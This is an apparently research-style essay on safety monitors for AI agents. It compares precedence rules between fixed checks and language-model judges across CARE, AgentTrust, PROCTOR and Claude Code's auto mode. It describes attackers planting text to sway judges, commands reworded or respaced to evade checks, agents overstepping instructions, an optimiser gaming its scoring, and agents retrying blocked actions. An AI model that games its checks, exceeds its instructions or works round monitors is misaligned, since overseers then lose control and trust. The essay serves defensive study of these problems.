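| One-way override | no answer, so the default applies | dangerous | dangerous |
| Weighing | 15% | 25% | 48% |

In case A, four rules let the host accept the judge's "read-only" verdict because no other signal classifies the tool. One-way override does not, because accepting the verdict would relax the host's cautious default. A designer who wants the judge to decide such cases must separately allow it to fill gaps. For sync_view, the evidence is too weak to skip the prompt. The judge read only the supplier's own description, so the 15% error estimate is probably too low, and even at 15% a prompt is worthwhile if a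 mistake would be more than 7 times as bad as an extra prompt. The host should keep asking the user until the judge has read the source code or somebody has tested the tool.

Case B is a conflict between a supplier's declaration and a check that the operator controls. The call runs only under permit-overrides or if the declaration comes first in the list. It should not run without approval, because the scanner examined this query, while the declaration describes the tool in general. The operator can check whether the declaration is accurate without a judge, by adding a second fixed rule that reads the database account's permissions. If the account cannot delete anything, this rule may lower the class, because neither the supplier nor the agent can change those permissions.

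In case C, only permit-overrides lets the judge's "harmless" verdict take precedence over the supplier's declaration of danger. The calculated risk is nearly one half, so the declaration should stand and the host should ask. If the operator tests the restore function and it still works after thirty days, they can write a rule that allows archive_records. A trusted person will then have lowered the class based on better evidence than the tool's description.

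### Why signals open to influence should only raise the class

The argument for one-way override depends on who can affect each signal. A supplier writes the declaration, and outsiders may write part of what the judge reads. Fixed rules are safer if they read facts that an attacker cannot change, such as an account's permissions. A rule that matches a tool's name lacks this protection, because the supplier chooses the name. The argument therefore does not automatically favour code over models.

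One-way override also assumes that an attacker wants a dangerous call to pass as safe. This is true of someone who wants to steal data or money. Someone who only wants to stop the agent from working would prefer that safe calls be classified as dangerous, and one-way override does not prevent that.

If both assumptions hold, a guarantee follows. Order the classes from safe to dangerous, let r be the class set by protected signals and j the class set by the judge, and take the stricter of the two:

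final class = max(r, j) ≥ r.

Under one-way override, the final class is never more lenient than r, whatever verdict the attacker gets from the judge. In the worked example, the fixed rule catches 600 of 1,000 dangerous calls. An attacker who controls the judge can get all 600 through if the judge may clear calls the rule has flagged, but none of them under one-way override.

Researchers who study malicious software use the same principle. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, write P ≼ P′ if an attacker can turn program P into program P′ with the changes at their disposal. A detector computes features φ(P), gives them a score f and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold τ. It is robust if, whenever P ≼ P′,

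f(φ(P)) ≥ τ ⟹ f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

A detector is robust if no change available to the attacker turns an alarm into a pass. This holds if the attacker's changes can only increase the features and the detector's score never falls when a feature increases. A detector with the second property is called monotone. Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one after suitable processing of its features. Full protection against a given set of changes therefore requires monotonicity, though it may be hidden in how the features are computed.

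Detectors without this property are vulnerable to padding. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes an attack that cut a detector's scores for malicious PDF files from nearly 100% to a median of about 33% by inserting extra content. Herzog and colleagues trace this weakness to adding up evidence, which lets harmless-looking features outweigh malicious ones. Chair and Varshney's rule also adds up evidence, so an attacker who can supply enough "safe" answers can cancel a fixed rule's match. Herzog and colleagues' own detector takes the maximum of each internal measure instead of the sum, and none of the five kinds of attack they tried evaded it.

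A language model judge alone is not monotone, because an added sentence such as "the security team has approved this transfer" may lower its estimate of the danger. Taking the maximum risk rating across signals prevents this error from overriding a protected rule's finding, though it does not correct the judge.

In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) prove the same result for programs that check whether an agent has finished its work properly. If work must pass both a fixed check and a model judge, adding the judge can never increase the share of defective work that gets through, however bad the judge is. It can only increase the share of good work rejected. If passing either check is enough, adding the judge can only increase the share of defective work that gets through and reduce the share of good work rejected, because work that fails the fixed check is still accepted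 if it passes the judge. Their software therefore requires both checks and reports an error if someone configures any other combination.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the fixed check. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks in their own released software that would accept missing work, so an agent could pass by deleting the file it was supposed to produce. After repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, but they accepted 23.3% of those damaged in new ways. Malware research has a similar limit, since Herzog and colleagues consider only attackers who add content and exclude those who remove or disguise it. An attacker who rephrases a command so that no rule matches it lowers r itself, and the maximum then gives no protection beyond the host's default and what the judge notices.

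The remaining premise is that a needless interruption does much less harm than a missed dangerous call. This is usually true of a single interruption, but the harm adds up over many.

### The cost in interruptions

If either the fixed rule or the judge can block a call, the false positive rate is

1 − (1 − 0.003)(1 − 0.11) = 11.3%.

The next table compares this arrangement with the alternatives. Its third column assumes the attacker can make the judge return "safe" for every dangerous call.

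| Who can block a call | Recall | Recall under attack | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fixed rule alone | 60% | 60% | 0.3% |
| The judge alone | 67% | 0% | 11% |
| Only both together | 40% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Either one | 87% | 60% | 11.3% |

Blocking a call when either signal flags it gives the best recall with or without an attack, but also the most false alarms. In a session of 50 harmless calls, the chance of no interruption is 0.887⁵⁰, or about 0.3%, and the average is between five and six interruptions. The fixed rule alone would interrupt 14% of such sessions. These figures assume that errors on different calls are independent. A judge may repeatedly flag the same kind of call, which would leave more sessions uninterrupted but interrupt others much more often.

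The 87% recall holds only if blocked calls stay blocked. If users who face that many prompts approve the dangerous calls along with the harmless ones, the judge's extra catches add little protection, and the fixed rule's prompts may also become less effective because they appear among so many false alarms.

The judge's false positives cause most of the interruptions, so lowering their rate would help most. At the 0.4% rate Anthropic measured for its two-stage judge, about 30% of the sessions would be interrupted. A designer can also send fewer calls to the judge, as CARE and Claude Code's automatic mode do, or let the judge escalate a call only to human review and leave blocking to fixed rules. Review keeps a judge's mistake from ending the task, but it doesn't reduce the number of prompts.

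An attacker can also plant text that makes the judge flag everything. This would stop the agent, or send its user so many prompts that one dangerous call gets through. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the attack that remains possible as denial of service. It harms a company whose agents answer customers, but people notice it quickly, unlike a theft that the system classified as safe.

### PROCTOR

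*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running PROCTOR, a system with this kind of precedence. PROCTOR optimises prompts rather than governing agents' actions. It repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the changes that improve the model's results, mostly in contract review.

1. One model diagnoses why the current prompt fails on some test cases, and another drafts a change.
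2. Code checks the change. It limits the number of edits and new examples, searches for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the changed prompt still has a valid format.
3. A judge, which Wahi calls the Teacher, grades the change for qualities that code cannot check, such as whether a new rule applies beyond the cases that prompted it.
4. If both approve, the system applies the change and reruns the test cases.
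5. If the pass rate falls, the system restores the old prompt.

PROCTOR applies a change only if both the code and the Teacher approve it, so the Teacher cannot override a rejection by the code.

Over about fifty rounds, the fixed checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six had passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three contained instructions to use files or commands, two added too many examples, one replaced the judge's scoring instructions with a placeholder, and one involved cheating with stored answers.

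The six reversals are the best evidence for the precedence rule, because in them a measurement overturned the Teacher's approval. The mechanical checks run before the Teacher sees a change, so their rejections don't show what the Teacher would have decided. The count is also less clear-cut than it looks, because Wahi writes elsewhere in the paper that only a human audit caught the placeholder, after the automatic selection had promoted it. Fixed code caused this mistake by substituting a middling score of 3 for every rating when the damaged prompt produced unreadable output. Those substituted scores happened to be closer to the human scores than the original judge's ratings were.

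Wahi also reports other failures. The drafting model's instructions allowed up to three new examples per change, but the mechanical check rejected any change with more than one, which caused both rejections for too many examples. The search for forbidden instructions recognises only known phrasings. When the Teacher rejects a draft, the drafting model gets up to three attempts and can see the earlier objections, so a change that finally passes may be better or may only suit this Teacher. An agent could gain approval in the same way by rewording a blocked call until the judge accepts it.

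The evidence is suggestive at best for agent safety. All the models came from one family, most test suites had fewer than 20 cases, and Wahi did not run a version in which the Teacher could overrule the code. More importantly, PROCTOR can try a change, measure the result and undo it, which is how it caught the six harmful changes that both earlier checks had missed. An agent often cannot undo deleting a database or sending an email, so a system that governs its actions has to rely on checks made before it acts.

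### The broken-leg objection

The psychologist Paul Meehl raised an objection to following rules mechanically. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that the man broke his leg this morning should disregard the formula, because broken legs are too rare for it to include.

Language model judges are attractive for the same reason. Suppose a fixed rule blocks the deletion of any table whose name begins with "prod", and the user asks the agent to remove prod_copy_test, which the agent created by mistake ten minutes earlier. The judge can learn this from the session history, but the rule checks only the table's name. Under one-way override, the call stays blocked even though the system has the information that would clear it. The example in which a 43% risk remained after the judge's "safe" verdict does not answer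 this objection, because that figure is an average over all such conflicts, and in this one the judge has strong evidence for its verdict.

Excellent reasons for an override are hard to recognise. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied courts where human judges decide on bail and may override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% outperformed it in both accuracy and fairness. Discretion can therefore add knowledge, but far more of these judges used it badly than well. The study concerns people, and language models' overrides might be better or worse.

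A judge can also see the decisive fact and misinterpret it. Wahi describes a software library that contained production passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge praised the error handling as defensive and gave the code 4 out of 5. An attacker who can write text that the judge reads will invent a reason for an exception, and the more persuasive a type of exception is, the more useful it is to imitate. For example, the text could state that the table is only a test copy, that the user approved the deletion earlier, or that the payee has just changed banks.

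One-way override still covers half of Meehl's cases, those in which the decisive fact makes a call *dangerous*. Suppose a rule permits any email to a colleague, but the user wrote an hour ago that nobody in finance should see the draft. The judge can block an email to finance that the rule would permit.

When the decisive fact makes a flagged call harmless, the judge cannot release the call, but it can show the user the blocked call and the evidence for an exception so that the user can decide quickly. If the same exception keeps coming up, the operator can turn it into a fixed rule. For prod_copy_test, the rule would let the agent delete a table if a log that the agent cannot edit shows that the agent created the table in the same session. This works for exceptions that somebody has noticed and that depend on a checkable fact.

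How many harmless calls stay blocked when the judge can't overrule a fixed rule depends on how good the rule is. In the worked example, the rule wrongly flags 297 of 99,000 harmless calls. The judge would release 264 of these, along with 198 dangerous calls, so the restriction blocks few harmless calls and prevents a lot of damage. If a badly written rule blocked most of a tool's legitimate calls, the restriction would keep far more of them blocked, but repairing that rule would be safer than letting a judge overrule every fixed rule.

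One-way override can still cause harm in two ways. When an agent works overnight, nobody is available to approve a wrongly blocked call, so the block may end its task. Blocking can also be more dangerous than allowing the action. If a password has leaked and a rule forbids agents to change passwords, the account stays open to the thief while the agent waits for approval. Operators can prepare for the emergencies they foresee, for example with a rule that lets the agent lock an account but not reopen it. In other emergencies, one-way override allows some avoidable harm, but it prevents attackers from manipulating the judge into lifting a block.

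## Systems that consult the model only on unresolved cases

Several working systems ask a language model judge only about cases that their fixed rules leave open. The judge's effect depends on how the system would handle those cases without it. If the system would block them, the judge can only release actions, which reduces false alarms but may let dangerous actions run. If the system would let them run, the judge can only stop actions, which catches more dangerous ones but adds false alarms. CARE, the shell-command guard by Liu and colleagues, blocks open cases by default, while AgentTrust, the system by Yang, mostly lets them run. In Claude Code's auto mode, the judge replaces a person who would otherwise have to approve each action.

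### How CARE classifies a command

CARE examines one shell command at a time, before it runs. It can read the command and enough of the file system to resolve paths, but not the user's request or the rest of the session.

1. Code rewrites the command into a standard form without running it. For example, it reassembles a deletion command that somebody has split across several variables.
2. Code gives the command four scores between 0 and 1, shown in the table below.
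3. Code adds the scores, with weights of 0.3 for the first three and 0.1 for the last.
4. CARE allows the command if the total is below 0.15 and denies it if the total is 0.35 or more. Totals in between form a middle band.
5. CARE denies a command in the middle band without asking the judge if any of three conditions holds. The command may match a rule from a public catalogue of attack techniques with a weighted confidence of at least 0.80. It may write to a protected path or touch a file that holds secrets. Or it may belong to a high-risk class, such as destroying data, with an action score of at least 0.70.
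6. The judge decides the remaining commands.

| Score | What it measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Action | what the program does | 0 for listing files, 0.40 for network transfers, 1.00 for wiping a disk |
| Path | which files it touches | 0.10 for reading system settings, 0.70 for changing them, 0.85 for reading cloud credentials |
| Pattern | whether any of 139 attack patterns matches | the rule's confidence, multiplied by 1.00, 0.85 or 0.60 depending on its source |
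| Structure | how the command is built | 0.05 for an ordinary pipe, 1.00 for piping text straight into an interpreter |

Suppose a developer's agent copies a build folder to another machine with rsync, a common file-transfer program. The action score is 0.40, the pattern score is 0.75 because a rule flags transfers between machines, and the other two are 0. The total is

0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345,

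which is just short of an automatic denial. None of the three conditions holds, so the judge decides, and in the researchers' example it allowed the copy.

The judge is Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight coding model. It receives the command, the total score and the names of the checks and rules that fired, and it outputs one word. Its instructions are to output "dangerous" whenever it is uncertain, and CARE denies the command if the output is unreadable. The judge does not receive the user's request, so it cannot recognise exceptions where the user wanted a suspicious-looking command.

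### What the judge added to CARE

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands, 220 of them dangerous. Of these commands, 117 fell in the middle band. The three conditions denied 94 of those, and the judge denied 20 of the remaining 23. The 3 it allowed were harmless rsync transfers.

The next table compares CARE with other ways of using the same model. The published counts don't include the last row, but they are detailed enough to calculate its range.

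| Arrangement | Dangerous commands caught | Harmless commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks alone, blocking the middle band | 75.91% | 1.82% |
| CARE, with the judge deciding 23 commands | 75.91% | 0.91% |
| The model judging every command alone | 67.27% | 11.25% |
| Blocking whatever the checks or the model flags | 82% to 85% | 11% to 13% |

The judge halved the false positive rate without letting any dangerous command through, but the difference is only three commands out of 329. If the judge made no real difference, three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). p would fall below 0.05 only with six or more such changes. A narrower rule for rsync might have allowed the same three commands without a model.

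CARE missed 53 dangerous commands, all of which scored below 0.15 and so never reached its judge. This is the weakness of letting fixed checks choose which cases the judge sees. When the model judged every command, it caught at least 14 of these 53 but also blocked far more harmless commands. When the model and the fixed checks disagreed, the checks were right in 70 cases and the model in 20. The comparison isn't perfectly fair to the model, because it had a different prompt when it judged every command and did not see the checks' evidence.

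No study of these systems set out to compare precedence rules, but one of CARE's variations comes close. Liu and colleagues switched off the condition on protected paths and secrets so that the judge could overrule this evidence, and kept the model, prompt and commands the same. The number of commands reaching the judge rose from 23 to 88. Recall fell from 75.91% to 70.00%, so 13 more dangerous commands got through, even though the judge was instructed to deny when in doubt. The false positive rate did not improve. The result comes from one fairly small model and the developers' own test set, so the comparison is worth repeating with a stronger judge.

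The judge's benefit was clearer on harmless tasks. Across 300 of them, with up to five turns each, the fixed checks alone denied 16 commands, CARE denied 4, and a model that judged every command denied 176. The agent completed 65.33% of the tasks with CARE, the same share as with no guard, compared with 64.33% with the fixed checks and 57.67% with the model judging every command. CARE averaged 2.3 milliseconds per command, compared with about 46 when the model judged every command, because CARE rarely called the model.

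### Tests in which the judge did harm

CARE did much worse on commands that a language model had written for harmful purposes. Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder write 600 commands from prompts with harmful aims, then used an isolated container to run the commands that each guard allowed. Without a guard, 74.83% of the 600 commands succeeded. The fixed checks alone reduced this to 37.33%, but adding the judge raised it to 52.50%, slightly more than when the model judged every command (51.33%). The judge had allowed 92 commands that the checks would have blocked.

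Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge was too lenient because the same model had written the commands. This is plausible, but they did not test a different judge. If they are right, a company that uses one model as both agent and judge would risk the same problem. Liu and colleagues recommend using only the fixed checks when preventing harm matters more than avoiding needless denials.

CARE also showed limits in two other tests. On 250 deliberately disguised dangerous commands, the judge released two that the fixed checks had caught. Having the model judge every command caught 98.4% of the disguised commands, against 90.8% for CARE, but also flagged 25.2% of the harmless commands in that test. On code from published exploits, CARE's F1 was 66.3 with the judge and 68.0 without it, while the simple list of 22 patterns scored 81.5. Exploit code often contains well-known destructive commands,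 which a simple list can match.

### AgentTrust

The judge in AgentTrust can make a verdict stricter but never more lenient. In the first version's main test of the judge, Yang consulted it about every action the rules had not blocked and took the stricter of the two verdicts, as under deny-overrides. On 300 scenarios, the judge caught 6 more of 129 dangerous actions, which lowered the false negative rate from 5.4% to 0.8%, but it wrongly flagged 9 more of 133 harmless ones.

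Yang then ran a pilot that consulted the judge only when the rules had returned "warn" or "escalate". It kept about 80% of the reduction in misses and about 30% of the increase in false positives. The model and the rules stayed the same, so the pilot comes close to testing the consultation rule alone. However, Yang gives no case counts, and the 30% figure is puzzling. Yang counts any verdict other than "allow" on a harmless action as a false positive, so every harmless action that reached the judge was already a false positive, and the judge could not have added any.

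The second version, which Yang published a month later, lets the judge raise a verdict only when its confidence passes a threshold. On the 630 independently written scenarios, this lowered the false negative rate from 6.1% to 0.9% and left the false positive rate at 2.1%. The judge caught about 18 more of the 344 dangerous actions, a much larger contribution than that of CARE's judge, which released three harmless commands. But Yang had already used these scenarios to patch the rules. The threshold also has to differ between model providers, so an operator would need labelled cases to set it.

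The judge matters most when a harmless action and a dangerous one look the same. A program that sends usage statistics to a server may use the same command as one that sends stolen data, with only the destination or content differing. On a set made up mainly of such cases, Yang's rules were 48.1% accurate, while four judges were between 83.6% and 85.2% accurate. Yang's additional rules for cloud services raised the rules' accuracy to 56% but did not help with databases or with attacks hidden in software packages. In such areas, consulting the judge only on unresolved cases saves little, because most cases are unresolved.

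The second version also turns some of the judge's verdicts into new fixed rules. In a simulation, this reduced the share of actions sent to the judge from 50% to 44%. But each new rule then takes precedence over the judge, although it is based only on the judge's earlier opinion. Yang's results with stored verdicts give some reason for caution. Letting the judge consult its own past verdicts on similar cases raised its accuracy by only 2 percentage points, while storing only verdicts on which two judges had agreed raised accuracy from 70% to 84%.

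### What reaches the judge in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode has far more users than CARE or AgentTrust. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August 2026, and later for interactive sessions on every plan. Its judge can allow or block actions, but it reviews only those not already decided by the user's rules or by the automatic approval of reads and project edits. These include most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. Project edits skip the judge because the user can review and undo them with version control.

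Suspending broad allow rules in auto mode matters because many people have them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands, often one broad enough to allow every Python script. Narrow allow rules stay in effect, and Anthropic warns that these can still let through a destructive input that the rule's author did not foresee. An optional setting therefore sends nearly all shell commands to the judge, even those the allow rules permit, which delays each command.

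Automatic approval of read-only commands depends on code recognising them correctly. Liu and colleagues cite a flaw in early versions of Claude Code that let attackers get past this check by rewriting the spaces in a command and abbreviating its options. In auto mode, a command that code wrongly classifies as read-only may never reach the judge.

Suppliers can also use declared metadata to make Claude Code treat a call more cautiously, but not less. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a supplier can mark an MCP tool as requiring the user's interaction. Claude Code then asks the user, and neither an allow rule nor the judge can waive the prompt. A supplier gains nothing by falsely marking a tool this way, since it would only annoy users with unnecessary prompts.

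### What the judge reads

The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, because the agent might otherwise persuade the judge with claims such as "the user implicitly approved it earlier". Anthropic also removes tool results, where instructions from outsiders are most likely to appear. A separate program scans those results and adds a warning for the agent if it finds a suspected attack.

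Anthropic tried other selections. When the judge also read the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The chosen selection also has a drawback. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the judge's input doesn't show whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up.

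Anthropic has since given the judge two more inputs. The judge now receives CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, code also checks whether there is any and passes the result to the judge. Claude Code ignores judge settings from a project's own folder so that a downloaded project can't supply its own exceptions. But a downloaded project can also contain a CLAUDE.md file, which may give attackers a new way to pass instructions to the judge.

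The documentation describes removing tool results from requests that Claude Code itself sends to the judge. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review the actions instead, as part of handling requests to the agent's own model.

### An order of precedence written in prose

Anthropic gives the judge its own order of precedence, written in ordinary language. Hard-deny rules, such as the one against sending code or secrets outside, apply regardless of what the user wants. Soft-deny rules cover destructive actions such as a force-push, which can overwrite the history of a shared project. Written exceptions can lift a soft-deny rule, and so can a user who names the exact action, for example by saying "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo".

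Because a model applies this order, even a hard-deny rule is weaker than a deny rule that code enforces. Wahi ran into this problem when one instruction in a prompt had to override another. The override failed when it was worded politely and came after the original command. It worked only once it stood at the top of its section and explicitly stated its priority. Anthropic tells administrators to use deny rules enforced by code for actions that must never run.

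The same caution applies to limits that a user sets in conversation. The judge treats "don't push" as a reason to block. But it finds that limit by rereading the conversation at each check, so the limit is lost if Claude Code shortens a long session and drops the message.

### Auto mode's error rates

The judge runs a quick filter that is biased towards blocking, then a slower review that uses the same material and may clear what the filter flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on its employees' real tool calls, 52 "overeager" actions where the agent had overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside.

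| Test | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls | false positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | false negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts | false negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only lower the class the first stage set, which is the reverse of a one-way override. It removed about 95% of the false alarms on real calls but more than doubled the share of missed overeager actions. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, then among 10,000 actions the second stage would prevent about 810 needless blocks and let through about one more dangerous action. That trade is worthwhile unless a missed dangerous action is nearly 800 times as bad as a needless block. It is surely worthwhile for edits to a draft, but probably not for the deletion of a production database.

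The 17% figure rests on about 9 misses among 52 cases, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused at the time or that someone flagged afterwards. The judge's miss rate on overeager actions that nobody noticed is unknown.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, it treated a user's request to clean up a proposed change as permission for a force-push. Changes to the prompt did not fix the problem without doing more harm than good. No fixed rule could easily settle such questions of consent, so the judge makes these errors in the cases where it is hardest to replace.

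### Later tests of auto mode

The more recent tests mostly favour auto mode, but Anthropic ran or commissioned all of them. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the judge more facts about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public, and the judge's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved judge caught about half of the ones it had previously missed, but let through about 2% of the ones it had previously caught.

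In another test, the firm Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to divert agents with planted instructions, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the judge's effect, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without the judge. The test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. OpenAI has since released a new version of that review.

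*Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed a destructive command. In one, the user asked the agent to run a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file. In the other, the user asked for a database update that also deleted three tables. Both commands were exactly what the user had requested, so a judge that compares the request with the command had little reason to block them. The researchers' own system first runs the command in a sandbox and gives its judge a short report of what changed. That judge blocked both commands, and the agent then found a safe way to finish each task. The report raised the cost slightly, from $0.017 to $0.019 per task.

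Although two selected cases can't show how often auto mode makes this mistake, they show that a judge may need better evidence more than greater authority. The operator of run_report in case B could use the same method by running the query on a copy of the database and checking whether any rows disappear.

### Passing cases to a person

A system can also send its hardest cases to a human. Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, propose this for tasks that no existing policy covers. An organisation gives each tool a risk score in advance. A model then works out which permissions the task needs, takes the highest risk score among the tools involved and estimates its own uncertainty. With R for the risk and v for the uncertainty, the system asks a security officer if

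R > θ_risk or v > θ_uncertainty,

and otherwise approves the task automatically.

In one of two invented scenarios, an agent wants to isolate a hacked database and restore it from a backup. Changing the firewall has a risk score of 9.5, above the limit of 8.0, and the model's uncertainty is 0.75, above the limit of 0.6, so a person decides. In the other, an agent wants to post a daily count of sales leads. The task has a risk score of 3.0 and an uncertainty of 0.10, and the system approves it.

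This design usefully prevents the judge's confidence from offsetting a high risk score. Fleming and colleagues have the model calculate the maximum, but an attacker may influence the model, so the protection would be firmer if code did the calculation. The maximum also misses dangerous combinations of tools that are each low in risk, such as one that reads private data and one that posts messages. Fleming and colleagues report no experiment. They warn that reviewers who see too many requests will stop reading them carefully.

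Evidence from Claude Code supports that warning. Users accepted 93% of permission prompts when Anthropic first described auto mode, and the share has since risen to 97%. In Anthropic's study, paid testers refused only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They stopped only 6 commands that auto mode would have allowed, so adding a second check by equally inattentive people would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

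People seem to pay attention to some questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan may be easier to judge because it covers many actions at once and describes them in terms of the user's goal, though users may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. A system that rarely asks a person and explains what is at stake will probably get more careful answers than the prompts in these studies did.

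Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode. They may have preferred manual approval for riskier work, which would explain part of the difference.

### When nobody is there to ask

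When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason instead of asking the user. The agent then usually finds another way, so a false alarm normally leads to one retry. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The limit matters because an agent can keep trying. With a 17% miss rate and independent errors, an agent that tries three times has a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance is probably lower, because a judge that has interpreted the user's wishes correctly once will tend to do so again.

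An unattended run has no user to go back to. When Anthropic first described auto mode, Claude Code ended such a run once it reached the limit on blocked actions. According to the current documentation, the agent now keeps working, though the blocked action still does not run. Users therefore no longer lose an overnight run because the judge didn't recognise one of their servers, which is a common reason for repeated blocks. But an agent can now try any number of times to get a dangerous action past the judge.

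Unattended runs now start in manual mode unless the user chooses otherwise. Claude Code then denies any call that would need approval unless the user has approved it in advance, for example with an allow rule. An operator who prefers auto mode for overnight work can still write deny rules for the worst outcomes and use a sandbox to restrict what the agent can reach, and both keep working however many times the agent tries.
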